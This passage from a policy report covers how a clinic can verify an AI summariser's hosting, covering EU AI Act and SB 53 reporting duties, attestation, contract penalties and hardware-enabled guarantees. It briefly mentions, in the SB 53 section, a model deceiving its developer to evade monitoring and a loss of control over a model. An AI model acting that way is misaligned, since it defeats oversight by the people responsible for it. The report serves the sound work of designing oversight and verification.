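The clinic is especially vulnerable because its safety case relies on clinicians to catch half of the two faulty summaries per 1,000 that pass the filter. If a green light made them read less carefully and they caught only 40%, the clinic would file 1.2 faulty summaries per 1,000, above its limit of 1.1. This could happen even if every entry in the message were accurate.

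The clinic should therefore not show clinicians an overall green light. When every condition is met, its software can pass on the summary with only the usual instruction to compare it with the letter. Anyone investigating a problem can still read the full message.

The clinic also needs to test its own response. Once a week, on a day the staff don't know in advance, the firm could send a test summary with an expired message, a wrong signature or a missing entry. If the summary looks normal on a clinician's screen, the clinic has found a software fault that months of genuine green messages would not have revealed.

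## Who has to report, who checks, and what a false report costs

The clinic's software can only read a message that the software firm and the host have agreed to send. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States don't yet require either company to send one. Most of the reports they do require go to authorities, with deadlines counted in days, so a buyer who wants evidence within minutes has to get it by contract.

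### Europe's rules and their new dates

The EU AI Act is strictest on high-risk systems. The clinic's summariser would be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment. If it counted as ordinary office software, most of the duties below would not apply. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the "provider", which here is the software firm, not the host. An organisation that uses the system, such as the clinic, is a "deployer".

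The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties on high-risk AI until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and national authorities were not yet fully set up.

| Duty | Who gets the information | How fast | What the clinic can check |
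|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs | The firm and the clinic each keep the logs they control | No duty to send them; both keep them for at least six months | Its own logs |
| Instructions for use | The clinic | Before use | How the tool does on its own letters, but not how the host runs it |
| Monitoring by the clinic | The firm, and the authority if there is a risk | Without undue delay | The clinic is the source |
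| Notice of a correction | The clinic, "where applicable" | No deadline for the notice | Very little |
| Post-market monitoring | The firm | Throughout the system's life | Nothing |
| Serious incident report | The authority | 2 to 15 days | Nothing |

The firm sends the clinic only the instructions and the correction notice. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the clinic to monitor the tool according to those instructions. If the clinic has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must stop using the tool and tell the firm and the authority. The clinic therefore has to notice problems without any legal right to check the model version, the precision or the filter in real time.

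ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information* gives the wording on corrections. A company that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers. A change that makes the summaries worse but leaves the tool within the law triggers no notice.

The firm has to file an incident report only if harm occurs. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. If the dose filter were off for a week and nobody got hurt, the firm would not have to file an incident report. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) reproduces the general deadline of 15 days after the firm or the clinic becomes aware of the incident. The law firm Jones Walker notes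 that the deadline can be as short as two days, depending on the incident's severity and type.

The start date of this duty is unclear. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as for the other high-risk duties. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 for both incident reporting and post-market monitoring of most AI in regulated products. The amendment postpones only three sections of the Act, and neither duty is in them, which favours the earlier date. But the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so until those rules apply it is hard to say who has the duty. The bank's reading seems more workable, though a cautious firm would still set up its incident process now.

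Some systems may remain exempt for much longer. The Act covers a high-risk system already on sale before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Suppose the firm starts selling its summariser in 2027 and the host replaces model A in 2029. The recital on this point doesn't settle whether the new model would count as a significant change.

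The host's duties mostly depend on whether it also developed the model. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation since August 2025, and that the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers share part of that documentation with companies that build on the model. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Neither the documentation nor the incident reports show which server answered the clinic at 14:03.

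A less prominent rule in the Act may be more useful. It requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. The July amendment added fines for breaching this duty. Once the duty applies, the firm could use such an agreement to demand attestation from its host.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train the largest models. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical incidents include losing control of a model when this injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer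 to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The reports are confidential, and the public will see only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Anthropic's customers would not have learned about the misrouted requests of August 2025 through either law. The laws also don't cover a company that only hosts a model somebody else trained, although such a company can compress the model or skip a filter. Ansari makes the broader criticism that compute thresholds in Europe and elsewhere depend on the computing power used in training, not on how a company runs the model afterwards.

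### What buyers can ask for

FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, shows how much a large buyer can require of its suppliers. Under its older process, a supplier described its security controls in long documents, and an assessor examined them at intervals. FedRAMP 20x, a redesign that began in 2025, instead uses Key Security Indicators. Each is a short statement of an outcome, such as that staff log in with phishing-resistant methods or that the service encrypts its network traffic. The supplier links each indicator to automated checks of its live systems and provides the results in machine-readable form. An independent assessor examines whether the checks measure what the supplier says they do.

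For the login indicator, a check could query the login system every night and list any account without the required protection. An agency's software could then read the result without anyone opening a document. This is close to the clinic's message, but FedRAMP wrote the indicators for cloud services in general, so an AI supplier could satisfy all of them while serving the wrong model. An agency that cares about this would have to add its own indicator, such as "the hash of the loaded model equals the approved value".

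Vendors promise much less about the model in their public terms for AI services. Ansari examined the documentation of four large vendors. OpenAI gives notice by email and on a web page before it retires a model, and gives customers time to switch. Amazon and Google follow their usual procedures for ending a cloud service. Anthropic's usage policy sets out when the company may slow, suspend or end a customer's access. The clinic's firm can learn from a retirement notice when model A will disappear, but not whether the host has compressed it before then.

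The firm can try to negotiate a stronger contract that names the model version and precision, requires notice before either changes, and gives the firm time to repeat its tests. The contract could also count a missing report as a failed condition, much as the power station rules substitute unfavourable values for missing data. Small customers will struggle to get such terms from a large host, but a hospital group or a government agency might succeed.

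### Setting the penalty

California's law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers. Under the EU Act, misleading an authority that has asked for information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. Neither rule would normally cover a host that falsely told the firm it was running model A at 16 bits, so the firm would have to rely on its contract or on general law against deceptive trading.

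How large a contractual penalty needs to be depends on how reliably the firm can detect a false report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the host would save €5,000 a month by secretly compressing the model. The firm runs a check every month, and the host pays a penalty *F* whenever the check flags it. If the check catches a dishonest host with probability *p* and wrongly flags an honest one with probability *f*, cheating stops paying when

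*F* > 5,000 / (*p* − *f*).

Outside tests are poor at detecting 8-bit compression. If they catch a cheating host 10% of the time (*p*) and wrongly flag an honest one 5% of the time (*f*), the penalty must exceed €100,000 to deter cheating. An honest host would then expect to lose €5,000 a month to false alarms, as much as a dishonest one saves by cheating, so no sensible company would sign. If attestation raises *p* to 90% and lowers *f* to 0.1%, a penalty of about €5,600 is enough, and false alarms cost an honest host less than €6 a month.

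Under the contract, the host should pay far less for a fault it reports itself than for one the firm discovers. If it pays €5,600 either way, it does better to say nothing and hope the check misses the fault.

### What the large vendors already have

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy examines which of 20 mechanisms for governing AI in use exist as products. Six monitor a service, seven verify claims about it and seven enforce limits on it. Ansari rated each on a four-point scale using academic papers and the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less depth, Amazon, as it stood on 22 May 2026. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

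| Rating | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial components in production | 15 | Usage counts for each request, output filters, rate limits |
| Near-term, roughly 2 to 3 years | 2 | Attested inference |
| Needs research, roughly 5 to 10 years | 2 | Zero-knowledge proofs, a hardware-backed certificate for each answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy use of each request as a monitoring signal |

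The top rating means only that a component is on the market, not that it gives outsiders evidence they can rely on. Reports of a model's test results have this rating, for example, although no vendor signs them cryptographically. Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's reasoning so that their own services can recognise it when a customer's software sends it back, but the signature doesn't give the customer independent proof of where the reasoning came from.

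Ansari attributes the rating for attested inference to vendors' product decisions, not to missing technology. Google and Amazon sell the isolated hardware, but none of the four vendors offers attested answers through its model API. Smaller companies have moved faster, and Cohere added attestation to its hosted service six days after the date on Ansari's paper. The rating therefore describes the largest vendors better than the whole market.

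Ansari also rated all 20 mechanisms against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles. Ansari rated 13 mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, but none adequate against a deployer (here, whoever runs the model) with the resources of a state. Seventeen were rated inadequate against that deployer and three partly effective: attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits. Such a deployer can run the model on its own machines, without a commercial platform's filters and meters. Most mechanisms also fell short against weaker deployers, with nine rated adequate at the lowest level of resources and two at the middle level.

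The ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater repeated seven of the 20 readiness ratings, chosen at random, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.74 when one-step differences counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they counted as full disagreement. With so few items, one more disagreement would have lowered the second figure to about 0.3. The taxonomy is good evidence that many components exist, but a one-step difference between two mechanisms' ratings is weak evidence that one is readier than the other.

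### Should reporting be compulsory?

The case for a legal duty to report starts with incentives. A host that announces a fault may lose customers, and it often loses nothing by keeping quiet, because customers can't see the fault. NTIA quotes three advocacy groups who argue that companies should have to prove their products are not harmful, and that the job should not be left to "under-resourced enforcement agencies or afflicted users". Voluntary disclosure does happen. Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in its contractors' filters, but did so four months after closing it.

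Market competition could solve part of this. NTIA suggests that rigorous, independent voluntary certification could help buyers compare products and encourage companies to compete on trustworthiness. That is plausible for the dose filter, because the clinic benefits from it and can choose another supplier. It is much less so for a filter against biological weapons, which protects the public rather than the paying customers. The argument for compulsion is therefore strongest for safeguards that protect third parties.

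Opponents first object that compliance is too burdensome. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments mainly provided more time. In its recitals, the European Union concedes that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected, but blames missing standards and authorities more than the duties themselves.

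Fixed costs also favour large companies. A reporting system that cost €200,000 a year to build and run (an invented figure) would take 20% of the revenue of a company earning €1 million and 0.02% for one earning €1 billion. Several commenters cited by NTIA made this objection to licensing, and one warned of a "regulatory moat" around established firms. Another feared that licensing would delay even the correction of errors in products already in use. A duty to report is less restrictive than a licence because a host can repair a fault at once and report the new hash afterwards. Shared open-source tools would reduce the fixed cost, but a small host would still spend a larger share of its revenue on reporting.

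Publishing reports of a failed safeguard can help attackers, which is a reason to send some of those reports only to a regulator. Reporting can also raise privacy concerns. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance, which is more intrusive than financial reporting. Most of the clinic's conditions avoid this problem because they concern the machine and its settings, not what people ask.

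False assurance is harder to deal with. A law has to specify what counts as compliance, and companies will concentrate on whatever it specifies. Ansari found that the four vendors' filters are designed differently. Amazon sells a configurable layer, Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers, OpenAI offers a separate free service that developers can call, and Google lets customers adjust the threshold for each category of harm. If a law required only the statement "filter active", it would cover four different levels of protection, and readers would not learn how much each filter misses. To be useful, the law would have to require companies to report the filter version, the coverage and the measured miss rate.

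Ansari also cites a proposal by O'Keefe and Frazier to let a rule take effect only once software can automate compliance at an acceptable cost. This fits the problem well because a duty to report model hashes could start years before a duty to report whether inputs resemble the tested ones. But companies would have a reason to keep compliance expensive, so someone else would have to judge when the cost had fallen far enough.

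### Four possible checkers

| Checker | What it is well placed to check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The host | Everything on its own servers, within seconds | It gains from a good result, and may overlook a whole route |
| The chip maker | Which software a machine loaded | An attacker steals a signing key, or nobody has examined the approved software |
| An independent auditor | Whether the software, tests and reference values are sound | The host pays for the audit, recognises the auditor's requests as Volkswagen's cars recognised a test, or changes the system afterwards |
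| A regulator | Confidential records, and totals across all customers | It lacks staff or expertise, or acts months later |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger way to use the chip as a checker. A second processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, with access to all data going in and out. Both would be inside an enclosure that erases the signing key if anyone tampers with it. This is meant to stop the physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their guarantees. The design could also allow a model to run only with its safeguards in place, and it would be open source so that rival states could inspect it.

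Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security and on the rules they can enforce. The proposal would also concentrate power. The processor could require regular updates, for example every three months, and stop a chip whose owner had not installed one. Whoever controlled the updates could shut down services that hospitals depend on, by mistake or on purpose.

Regulators have the strongest legal powers. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the AI Office can now demand information, carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing breaches. It must also publish its decisions on breaches and name the companies. But when a national authority asks it to act, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Its exclusive role mainly covers systems whose maker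 belongs to the same group as the model's developer, so a national authority would supervise the clinic's firm, which uses another company's model.

The most practical arrangement for the clinic combines the chip maker's signature with an auditor's list of approved hashes. To pass off model B as model A, a host would then have to forge the hardware evidence or get a false entry onto the list.
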